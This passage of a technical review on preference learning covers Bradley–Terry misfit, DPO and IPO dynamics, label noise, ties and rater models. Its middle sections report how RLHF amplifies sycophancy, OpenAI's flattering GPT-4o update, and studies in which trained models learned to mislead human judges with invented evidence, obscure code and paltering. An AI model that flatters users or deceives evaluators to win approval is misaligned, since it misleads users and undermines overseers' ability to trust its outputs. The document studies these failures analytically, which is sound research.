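Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models with different pairs of sources. They approximated log(π+/π−) with the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' rates of giving in to objections. This measure explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. The approximation is loose because they measured the rates on questions with objections, while the training pairs mostly contained other material. Larger models also tended to give in more, so the correlation may partly reflect differences in size. The swapped labels are more convincing evidence that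 the trait came from the contrast between the sources. A developer who uses this method should therefore compare the two models' habits as well as their benchmark results.

### Edited outputs

The derivation requires the two outputs to be independent given the prompt, which they aren't when one is an edited version of the other. Stephan and colleagues, for example, made each preferred output by asking a model to revise the dispreferred one, so their data don't satisfy the assumption behind their formula.

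An editor might make terse answers more detailed, detailed answers friendlier, and friendly answers terser. If every edited version counts as preferred, detailed answers always beat terse ones, friendly ones always beat detailed ones, and terse ones always beat friendly ones. These preferences form a cycle, even though a single editor produced every label. If the outputs were drawn independently from two sources, no cycle could occur.

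Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating a strong dependence between the preferred and dispreferred outputs as a warning that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit. For data with human labels, this warning would often be false, because independence is sufficient for the model to fit but not necessary. Suppose each output comes from a 50–50 mixture of y and y', and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and choose y over y' 80% of the time. Then y is the preferred output in 65% of records, and y' is the dispreferred output in 65%. If the preferred and dispreferred outputs were independent, y would be preferred to y' in 42.25% of records, but the actual figure is 40%. This dependence would be detectable in a large enough sample even though the model is exactly right.

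Editing may still be worthwhile because an edited answer keeps most of the original's wording and layout, so the two answers differ in fewer irrelevant ways. A developer might reasonably accept some misfit to get a preference about the intended change.

### Margin and connectivity

Even when true scores exist, a model learns them faster from some sets of pairs than from others. Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that affect this. One is the margin of a pair, which is the difference between its true scores. A model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating that difference is smaller than the margin, so pairs with large margins are easier to order correctly.

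Connectivity measures how well the training pairs determine the scores of the outputs on which the model will be tested. Take two candidate score functions, f and g. Connectivity is the smallest possible value, over all choices of f and g, of

E_train[ ( (f(y) − f(y')) − (g(y) − g(y')) )² ] / Var_test[ f(y) − g(y) ].

The numerator measures how much the two functions disagree about the training pairs, and the denominator measures how much they disagree about the test outputs. If connectivity is zero, two functions can agree on every training pair and still disagree on the test outputs, and no amount of training data will show which is right.

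If three test outputs, A, B and C, are equally common and their scores are unrestricted, connectivity is 3 when all three pairs are equally common in training. It is 1.5 when the training data contain only A–B and B–C pairs, and 0 when they contain only A–B pairs, because the data then don't determine C's score. The theoretical limit on the error is inversely proportional to connectivity, so it doubles when connectivity falls from 3 to 1.5.

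In the simulations, connectivity fell when almost all the dispreferred outputs were very good or very bad. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. Choosing pairs to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. HH-RLHF, from Bai and colleagues, covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and PKU-SafeRLHF also concentrates on safety. SHP comes from votes on Reddit, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They tested all four on UltraFeedback prompts, with labels from another reward model.

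| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

UltraFeedback comes first, with large margins and fairly high connectivity. SHP comes second, with the smallest margins but the highest connectivity. This pattern fits the theory, but four datasets are too few to test it properly. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF and slightly higher accuracy. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of prompt. The margins are those of the trained models, since nobody knows the true ones.

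### Fresh samples or a fixed dataset

A developer can collect all the pairs before training or keep collecting new ones from the current policy. Fresh samples are useful because they contain the mistakes the policy makes now. They also become more useful for comparison as the policy improves. Suppose two good outputs have scores of 1 and 0. Against a bad output with a score of −4, raters choose them 99.3% and 98.2% of the time, so these comparisons barely distinguish the two. When the two are compared directly, raters choose the better one 73% of the time. Once the policy produces mostly good outputs, its samples provide more of these direct comparisons.

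Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a related result about coverage, which is how well a policy's samples cover the outputs that the best policy would write. If each batch is large enough, a round of DPO gives the policy better coverage, so the next batch is more informative. The distance to the best policy then shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. A method limited to samples from the starting policy converges more slowly, with a penalty for poor coverage that can be exponentially large. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the policy can express the best solution. Kim and colleagues also design a way of choosing pairs that needs only two rounds, so a carefully chosen dataset can replace much of the repeated sampling.

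Experimental results are less consistent. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models on either UltraFeedback answers or each model's own answers, using the same preference model to label both. The table shows the change in each model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following that adjusts for answer length.

| Model | Fixed answers | Fresh answers |
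| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) | +3.1 points | +9.5 points |
| Zephyr (7 billion) | +12.7 points | +5.6 points |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | +0.2 points | −1.6 points |

After a first round of training on fixed answers, Zephyr gained another 12.5 points from answers it had freshly generated, but only 3.0 from more fixed ones. The researchers propose that training has two stages, in which a model first needs varied answers, including some it couldn't have written, and later needs high-quality answers close to its own. This is plausible for Zephyr, which had to learn what good answers look like before its own samples were worth comparing. Fresh sampling would be wasted on a model like Phi-2 that never reaches the second stage.

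*CroCo* (2026), a paper on training models in several languages, supports using outputs from the model being trained. A 9-billion-parameter model improved in 10 of 14 settings when it learned from its own outputs. With outputs from a 3-billion-parameter model, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the data rather than its quality, but the other model was also smaller, so this is hard to establish.

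The main argument for a fixed dataset is that anyone can reuse it, while each fresh batch needs new labels. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly weekly with human raters, but many recent methods use an AI judge because people label too slowly. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the developer generates one batch from the current model before training and mixes it with existing pairs.

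Misfit is another reason for mixing, because fresh sampling changes the baseline in every round. Chen and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of IPO can keep oscillating when preferences form a cycle. In the 70% cycle, suppose each round uses the previous round's policy as μ, with τ = 0.1 and a fixed uniform reference policy. If the first policy produces A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each, the imbalance grows, and after about a dozen rounds the most likely output keeps changing and sometimes has a probability above 55%. With τ = 0.2, the policy settles at a probability of one third for each output.

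Changing the reference policy as well can make the trained policy collapse onto one output, even without a cycle. Suppose raters choose A over B 60% of the time, and each round's policy becomes the next round's reference. With τ = 0.1, each round of IPO multiplies the odds of A by e. After five rounds, a policy that started at 50–50 produces A 99.3% of the time, although raters still choose B 40% of the time.

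Chen and colleagues find that less aggressive updates and less reliance on fresh samples can prevent these problems. In the cycle with τ = 0.1, drawing half of the outputs from a fixed uniform source is enough to make the oscillation die out.

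## What a trained model inherits when raters do not fit the assumed model

Random mistakes average out as labels accumulate, but a bias that most raters share does not. If raters slightly prefer flattery, training can produce a model that habitually flatters users.

### Errors that more labels can average out

Suppose a share ε of labels is reversed at random, regardless of what the outputs contain. Like the coin-flip answers discussed earlier, these errors make a preference look weaker but don't change which output the majority favors, as long as ε is below one half. They multiply the preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε, so a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to measure it equally well. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are wrong, nine times when a third are wrong, and 100 times when 45% are wrong.

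A developer who knows ε can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for DPO, where ℓ(y_w, y_l) is the usual loss on a pair:

[ (1 − ε) · ℓ(y_w, y_l) − ε · ℓ(y_l, y_w) ] / (1 − 2ε).

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on the correct labels. The correction fails at an error rate of ε = ½, where the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information. The guide puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%. The correction works only if errors are unrelated to the outputs.

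Wu, who ran the experiment with secretly swapped choices, also measured how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion) on about 161,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, with 0% to 50% of the labels swapped at random. The reward margin is the average amount by which a model scores the preferred output above the dispreferred one on unaltered test pairs. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, and swapping 32.6% halved it for Gemma-2.

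A well-fitted Bradley–Terry model should produce much of this shrinkage. If raters choose y 80% of the time, the score difference is 1.39. Reversing 22% of the labels lowers the observed rate to 67% and halves the fitted difference to 0.69. The outputs stay in the same order, and a developer could compensate by halving τ. By this reasoning, reversing 25% of labels should halve even the smallest differences, so Gemma-2 was more robust than the formula predicts.

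Accuracy, the measure developers usually check, hardly moved at low rates of corruption. The table gives DeBERTa's results.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

With 10% of labels swapped, the model's choice changed on about one pair in nine, but almost as many changes went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some of these changes would probably have occurred if Wu had retrained the model on the unswapped labels with a different random seed. The dataset already contained errors before the swaps, so the true error rates are higher than the swap rates.

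Wu then used the corrupted DeBERTa models for best-of-N selection, in which a policy generates N outputs and the one with the highest reward-model score is kept. Wu generated up to 64 outputs for each of 200 prompts and scored the selected ones with the clean reward model. Selection with the clean model raised the average score by 0.335. With half the labels swapped, selection was no better than picking at random, yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as N grew, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight. A rising reward during optimisation therefore isn't evidence that the outputs are getting better. The corrupted model's scores also had a rank correlation of 0.39 with length, so selection would have favoured longer outputs even though the labels contained no preference for them.

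These experiments stop short of training a policy with reinforcement learning, and production reward models are usually much larger.

### Errors on close pairs

Real raters' mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and argues that optimising a policy amplifies the reward model's errors.

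Wu tested uneven errors by swapping the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins or the 30% with the smallest. Swapping the large-margin pairs left most of the signal intact, but swapping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. After the small-margin swap, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random.

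This is surprising, since a reversed label on a clear pair contradicts the other data more strongly and adds more to the loss. Wu's test is also harsher than ordinary confusion because it reversed every label in the group. Raters who can't tell two outputs apart choose at random, so about half their labels still match the better output. Collecting more reversed labels would only repeat the error.

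### How training amplifies a small bias

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when an error of this sort grows. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. They divide the possible outputs for a prompt containing such a belief into those that agree and those that correct it.

As before, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). Let a be the reference policy's probability of agreeing, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average values of exp(r(y)/τ) among its agreeing and correcting outputs. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

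a(1 − a)(m₁ − m₀) / ( a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₀ ).

Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy close to the reference policy, this simplifies: agreement increases when agreeing outputs score higher on average.

To connect the scores to the labels, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one output agrees and the other corrects. They average the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing output across these pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, this average equals the mean score of the agreeing outputs minus the mean score of the correcting ones. A positive value therefore predicts that weak optimisation will increase agreement.

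Suppose all agreeing outputs have one score, all correcting outputs have another, and the reference policy agrees 20% of the time. The table shows how often the best policy agrees.

| How often raters choose the agreeing output | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 52% | 21% | 36% |
| 55% | 23% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 94% |

Raters who choose agreement 55% of the time are close to indifferent, but a policy trained on their choices with τ = 0.1 agrees with false beliefs two-thirds of the time. The same arithmetic amplifies slight preferences for length, confident tone, or any other feature the policy can vary.

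The effect also depends on the reference policy. If that policy agrees only 0.1% of the time, the same 55% preference raises the rate to 0.7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy confident in its own knowledge is largely protected. This holds for mild biases, but a 60% preference would raise the rate to 5.5%.

They also derive the smallest correction that stops agreement from increasing, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of every agreeing output. In the 55% example, the penalty is 0.2. To apply it, a developer needs a reliable way to detect false beliefs in prompts and agreement in outputs, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

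Some raters may favour agreement because they find it supportive, and others because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the outputs. Bai and colleagues collected their data this way, and so does any chatbot that asks its users for feedback.

### Evidence from reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one. For each question, they had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. They scored these with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

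They then applied best-of-N selection to another model's answers. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is weaker support than it seems, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so the result was expected. The policy was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

These experiments test how reward scores affect behaviour, but not how labels affect scores, because nobody measured how often the raters behind these reward models had chosen the agreeing answer. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so some of the score gap may also reflect tone, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge.

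### When the average log-odds mislead

Even when the Bradley–Terry model is right, comparing the average scores of agreeing and correcting outputs predicts the effect of training only when optimisation is weak. Suppose all correcting outputs have the same score. Of the agreeing outputs, 90% are persuasive, and raters prefer them to a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% are grovelling, and raters prefer them only 1% of the time. The average log-odds for agreeing outputs are slightly negative, at −0.09, because raters so rarely choose the grovelling ones. Very weak optimisation therefore reduces agreement. With stronger optimisation, once τ is below about 10, agreement rises because training removes the grovelling outputs and keeps the persuasive ones. At τ = 0.1, it goes from 20% to 93%.

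When raters do not fit the assumed model, the average log-odds can indicate the wrong direction even under weak optimisation. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four outputs, where A and B agree with the user and C and D correct the user. The reference policy produces A 10% of the time, B 50%, C 30% and D 10%. The table compares raters' choices on pairs of one agreeing and one correcting output with the predictions of the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model.

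| Mixed pair | Raters choose the agreeing output | Fitted model predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and C | 41.4% | 39.7% |
| A and D | 12.6% | 50.2% |
| B and C | 35.6% | 47.0% |
| B and D | 98.0% | 57.6% |

Training reduces agreement because the fitted scores of the agreeing outputs are 0.066 lower on average, even though the average log-odds of +0.316 predict more agreement. With τ = 0.1, agreement falls from 60% to 33%.

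The positive average comes almost entirely from raters choosing B over D 98% of the time. The fitted model can't reproduce that preference, because raters also choose D over C 94% of the time and C over B 64% of the time, which completes a cycle. Overall, the agreeing outputs lose slightly more than half of the mixed comparisons.

In this example, the labels give a false alarm. If C and D were the agreeing outputs instead, the average log-odds would be −0.316, which would be falsely reassuring because training with τ = 0.1 would raise agreement from 40% to 67%.

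Shapira and colleagues prove that the prediction is safe if the average log-odds exceed ε/(δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the average error of the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all true and fitted probabilities on those pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the average error is three percentage points and the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the threshold is 0.33, which corresponds to raters choosing agreement 58% of the time. A 55% preference falls below that threshold, although the earlier table shows how much damage such a preference can do. A developer who already has the reward model can avoid the problem by comparing the scores directly.

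### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes in unusual detail a model that became more sycophantic after a change in training. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. By OpenAI's account, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had judged this behaviour unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

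The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

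The checks before release had mostly looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' response.

The incident shows that users can favour a model that its developer later judges to be worse, and that ordinary release tests can miss the problem. It fits the amplification mechanism well but doesn't show that preference pairs caused the sycophancy. A thumbs-up rates a single answer rather than comparing two, several things changed at once, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The company also doesn't say what the primary signal consisted of. If it relied on preference pairs, those pairs may have been limiting sycophancy.

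The trial is more relevant to preference labels because OpenAI uses side-by-side comparisons among its measures in such tests, though it didn't report them separately. It is also debatable whether the users' ratings were errors. They may have accurately reflected what users liked at the time, but they were poor substitutes for the judgement of OpenAI, whose published guidelines discourage sycophancy.

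Other evidence suggests that the timing of the rating matters. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. In about 50 cases, people sent partners, relatives or exes messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, and many quickly regretted it. A rating collected before the message was sent could not reflect that regret. Such cases were very rare, and they don't show how often approval and later regret go together.

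### Raters who cannot check the answer

Raters may also approve a wrong answer because they lack the time or knowledge to find the mistake. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes such approvals more common. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

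People then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question and access to the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and training reward | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs people accepted, before → after |
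| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely raised the share that were correct. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. People spent as much time on these outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly more. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

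*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll on the ICLR conference's blog, cast serious doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. They found that the study's code had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward models never saw the stories. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and training could reward only persuasion. On the programming task, the code had also truncated about a third of the prompts.

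The critics repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer model that could read them, and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall, so the original decline was not robust. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

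In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers defend the reward model's limited information as realistic, since people with little time can't check a long text either. This fairly describes some rating work, but a rater with the story and three minutes still has more information than a reward model without the story. The human results remain good evidence that a policy can become more convincing without becoming more accurate when its judge can't check the facts, but they are poor evidence that this usually happens.

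*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern on another task. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the evaluator's top rating, but all four kinds of misleading language the study measured became more common. One was paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements.

### The case that training works well anyway

Developers have trained useful assistants on preference pairs for years, although few of them would claim that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. One defence of the practice is that most labelling errors are random and that random errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) added random errors to 25% of training labels, and the resulting reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, close to its score without them. Scores fell more on reasoning and difficult chat questions than on safety questions.

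*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* helps explain this robustness. In its theoretical model, the best achievable improvement in true reward grows in proportion to

√( min( log M, K ) ),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed between the trained policy and the reference policy. Bradley–Terry noise leaves this rate of growth unchanged. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, losing labels costs little. If a third of 300,000 labels were reversed at random, they would be worth about as much as 33,000 clean ones, but √(log M) would fall by only 9%. The formula also implies that a developer gains little by letting K grow beyond log M. The experiments supported the predicted growth with M, though they used a large reward model in place of human raters.

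*Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested systematic shifts in how raters use the grading scale and found almost no effect. This suggests that raters who are too generous or too strict do little harm. The test didn't cover raters who prefer longer answers or answers that agree with them. Those preferences favour some outputs over others, so a policy can learn to exploit them.

However, systematic errors don't always dominate. Every prompt in the sycophancy experiments put some pressure on the model to agree, yet the reward models favoured correction on 60% to 70% of them. On those prompts, optimisation made the answers more truthful.

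High win rates, such as the 85% that the largest InstructGPT model achieved against GPT-3, show that judges prefer the trained model. They can't rule out systematic error when the judges share the biases of the raters who supplied the training data. If both groups favor flattery, for example, a more flattering model will win more comparisons. Win rates can also miss errors from pooling raters' preferences, because a method that overrides a minority's strong preferences can still please most judges.

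Tests with an answer key avoid this problem, so the repaired replication, which used one, is the best evidence for the defence. A reward model given the story raised accuracy by 23 percentage points without access to the key during policy training. But there is no answer key for emotional support or political neutrality, where Ghafouri and colleagues most doubt that raters have stable preferences.

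## Whether to change the model of the rater or the way raters are questioned

Where no answer key exists, a developer who suspects that the rater model fits poorly can keep the labels and fit a model with different assumptions about raters. Or they can question raters differently, so that the choices come closer to the assumed model or contain more information. Keeping the labels is cheaper, and sometimes the standard model is good enough. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites a proof, for the related problem of inferring rewards from behaviour, that the logistic choice model is robust to quite a range of specific errors.

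### Adding ties to the model

Many developers throw away pairs in which neither output is clearly better. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) keep these pairs and replace the Bradley–Terry model in DPO with one of two older formulas that give ties their own probability.

Rao and Kupper's formula, from 1967, assumes that a rater declares a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than some threshold α. If d is the score difference r(x, y) − r(x, y'), then

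P(y wins) = σ(d − α) and P(y' wins) = σ(−d − α),

and ties take up the remaining probability. Davidson's formula, from 1970, keeps Luce's axiom instead, so the odds of y winning against y' winning are the same as without ties. The table takes a pair that would split 80–20 under Bradley–Terry and sets both formulas so that two equally good outputs tie half the time.

| Formula | y wins | Tie | y' wins | y's share of the decisive choices |
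| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | 80% | – | 20% | 80% |
| Rao–Kupper | 57% | 35% | 8% | 88% |
| Davidson | 44% | 44% | 11% | 80% |

Deleting ties wastes labels but doesn't distort the scores if Davidson's formula is right. If Rao and Kupper's is right, deleting ties exaggerates the score differences, and the remaining choices no longer fit Bradley–Terry exactly.

In training, a recorded win pushes the two scores apart and a tie pulls them together. Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and summarisation. In the translation tests, they sampled 32 outputs for each sentence and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO made the translations worse. With either tie formula, quality was about as high as with DPO on clear pairs alone, and the policy stayed closer to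 the reference policy.

The tie formulas also made the trained models better at recognising ties. With the weakest penalty and the Rao–Kupper rule, a model trained by DPO on clear pairs correctly classified 60.1% of new translation pairs as a win for one side or a tie. Adding ties to its training data raised this to 67.0%, and also changing the formula raised it to 73.1%, so roughly half of the gain came from keeping the ties in the data. Together, the two changes lowered accuracy on clear pairs from 87.1% to 74.5% and raised accuracy on ties from 33.1% to 71.7%.

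These ties came from an automatic score for translation and from a DPO model's own score differences for summarisation, not from human raters. A person who clicks "tie" might think the two answers are equally good, or might not have read either. The formulas count both cases as evidence that the scores are close.

### Parameters for individual raters

If the dataset records who made each choice, a developer can give every rater h a sharpness η_h:

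P(h chooses y) = σ( η_h · [ r(x, y) − r(x, y') ] ).

A rater whose sharpness η_h is 0 chooses at random, so their labels don't affect the learned scores. On close pairs, a label from a rater with half the usual sharpness carries a quarter as much information about the score difference. Weighting labels this way handles careless raters efficiently, but it works badly when raters disagree. Suppose 70% of raters share one set of preferences and 30% have exactly the opposite. The model fits perfectly if the minority's sharpness is −1, but then each of their labels counts as evidence for the majority's scores.

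A developer can instead model raters as having different tastes. Adding the term b_h · [ length(y) − length(y') ] inside σ allows some raters to like long outputs more than others do. The developer can estimate these differences from the labels, but not a taste that all raters share, because raising every b_h by the same amount and lowering each output's score in proportion to its length leaves every prediction unchanged. The developer therefore has to decide whether a shared liking for length is part of quality.

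Estimating personal parameters also takes many labels per person. The median Community Alignment rater completed 26 conversations. With one label from each, we could estimate how often that rater picks the longer output only to within about 19 percentage points. Pooling information across raters helps, but it pulls the estimates for unusual people towards the average. None of this is possible with anonymous pairs, which can't even be used to identify types of rater.

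### VRPO

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, accept that the simple model may be wrong and try to fit it more precisely. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), first trains a more flexible auxiliary model q on the same labels. This can be a model that compares vectors. VRPO then trains the simple model on a loss with three parts:

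- the usual loss on the recorded label,
- minus the loss that q predicts, on average, for the same pair,
- plus the loss that q predicts, on average, for fresh pairs drawn from the behaviour policy μ.

If the developer knows μ, the last two parts have the same average, so they cancel out over many pairs and don't change what the simple model is fitted to. In a finite dataset they don't cancel exactly, and the difference corrects for chance in which outputs were sampled.

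These accidents of sampling matter when the simple model doesn't fit, because the fitted scores then depend on the mix of pairs. In the 70% cycle, with μ generating A, B and C equally often, unlimited data would give a three-way tie. If the dataset happens to contain few comparisons of A with C, the fitted scores move away from that tie, and VRPO moves them back towards it. VRPO corrects very little when the simple model fits.

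VRPO doesn't remove the misfit, because a three-way tie still describes a cycle poorly. Ye and colleagues prove that, in general, part of the trained policy's expected shortfall comes from using the wrong model and part from estimating that model with limited data, and that VRPO reduces only the second part.

The measured gains are still large. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data from Bai and colleagues, VRPO's answers beat DPO's 78% to 81% of the time, depending on how randomly the policies sampled. They beat those of the strongest competitor, a DPO variant designed for noisy labels, 53% to 64% of the time. On a broader set of instructions, after adjusting for length, VRPO beat the starting model in 93.0% of comparisons and the competitor beat it in 92.2%. The gains were also smaller on Reddit summaries, where a model trained on a filtered version of the data stood in for μ.

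GPT models judged all these comparisons, so the figures don't show that people would prefer the answers. The assumption about μ is also doubtful for the dialogue data, because Ye and colleagues approximated μ by fine-tuning one model on the dataset, but many different models wrote the original outputs. VRPO would better suit a developer who collects new pairs from a single known policy.

### Whether people judge outcomes or decisions

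Sometimes the wrong assumption concerns what raters are judging. When researchers train robots or game-playing agents, raters usually compare short sequences of actions, and the standard model assumes that they add up the reward in each one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge regret, meaning how far a sequence falls short of the best possible decisions. If actions have predictable results,

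regret = (best total achievable from the start) − (reward so far + best total achievable from the end).

Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. Driving two steps towards the destination gives a summed reward of −2 and leaves three steps to go, so the regret is 0. Driving two steps away also gives −2 but leaves seven steps to go, so the regret is 4. A model based on summed reward predicts that raters would split 50–50 between the two, while one based on regret predicts that they would choose the first 98% of the time, which seems much more likely.

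Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the rewards in a delivery game and collected 1,812 choices between short drives. The regret model predicted unseen choices with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. It also led more often to a nearly optimal driving policy when datasets were small, though both models did well with large ones.

The difference between the two assumptions currently matters less for chat assistants. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note that most language-model training treats an answer as a single step, which largely removes the difference. They credit *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) with showing that the main fine-tuning method follows from either assumption. The difference should matter more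 when raters judge agents partway through a long task.

### Teaching raters to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then used the same kind of game to test three ways of getting people's preferences to match whichever model the developer had chosen. The first displayed each drive's summed reward or regret next to it. The second taught people to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it, with practice and feedback. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making".

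The table shows the share of choices that matched the target rule exactly.

| Intervention | Target rule | Control group | With the intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displaying the quantity | Summed reward | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Summed reward | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Summed reward | 60.0% | 86.3% |
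| Training, then a different game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Summed reward | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The control groups' preferences fit regret better than summed reward every time, which supports the earlier finding but also left less room for the match with regret to improve. In a version of the game with random events, the question about decision-making reduced that match from 65.9% to 61.2%. The paper's conclusion describes the effect of rewording more favourably than these figures justify.

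Showing raters the quantity isn't practical, because a developer who could calculate it would not need raters. The practical interventions were tested on only nine or ten people per group, and the statistical analysis treated choices as independent even though each person made about 50. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also excluded many people for misunderstanding the game. In the main training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people in the control group but only 1 of 11 in the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

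A closer fit didn't always produce a better reward function, either. People trained on summed reward followed the rule much more closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed poorly, probably because the dataset had too few pairs in which one drive ended early and the summed-reward model needs such pairs to learn whether finishing is good. Adding 50 artificial pairs of this kind improved the results considerably.

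### Whether training changes the preference

One could object that a rater who has learned a formula no longer reports a preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they changed only how people turned their values into choices. This defence is reasonable for their game, because they set the rewards, taught them to everyone and tested whether people had understood them.

The survey results give the objection some support. People trained on summed reward rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for people trained on regret. In the experiment with a second game, the ratings were 4.8 and 6.6, yet only training on summed reward changed people's choices. The trained groups also answered a different question. People in the summed-reward group said "which path has the highest score so far" instead of stating a preference. Much of the improvement may therefore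 come from people following instructions and doing arithmetic.

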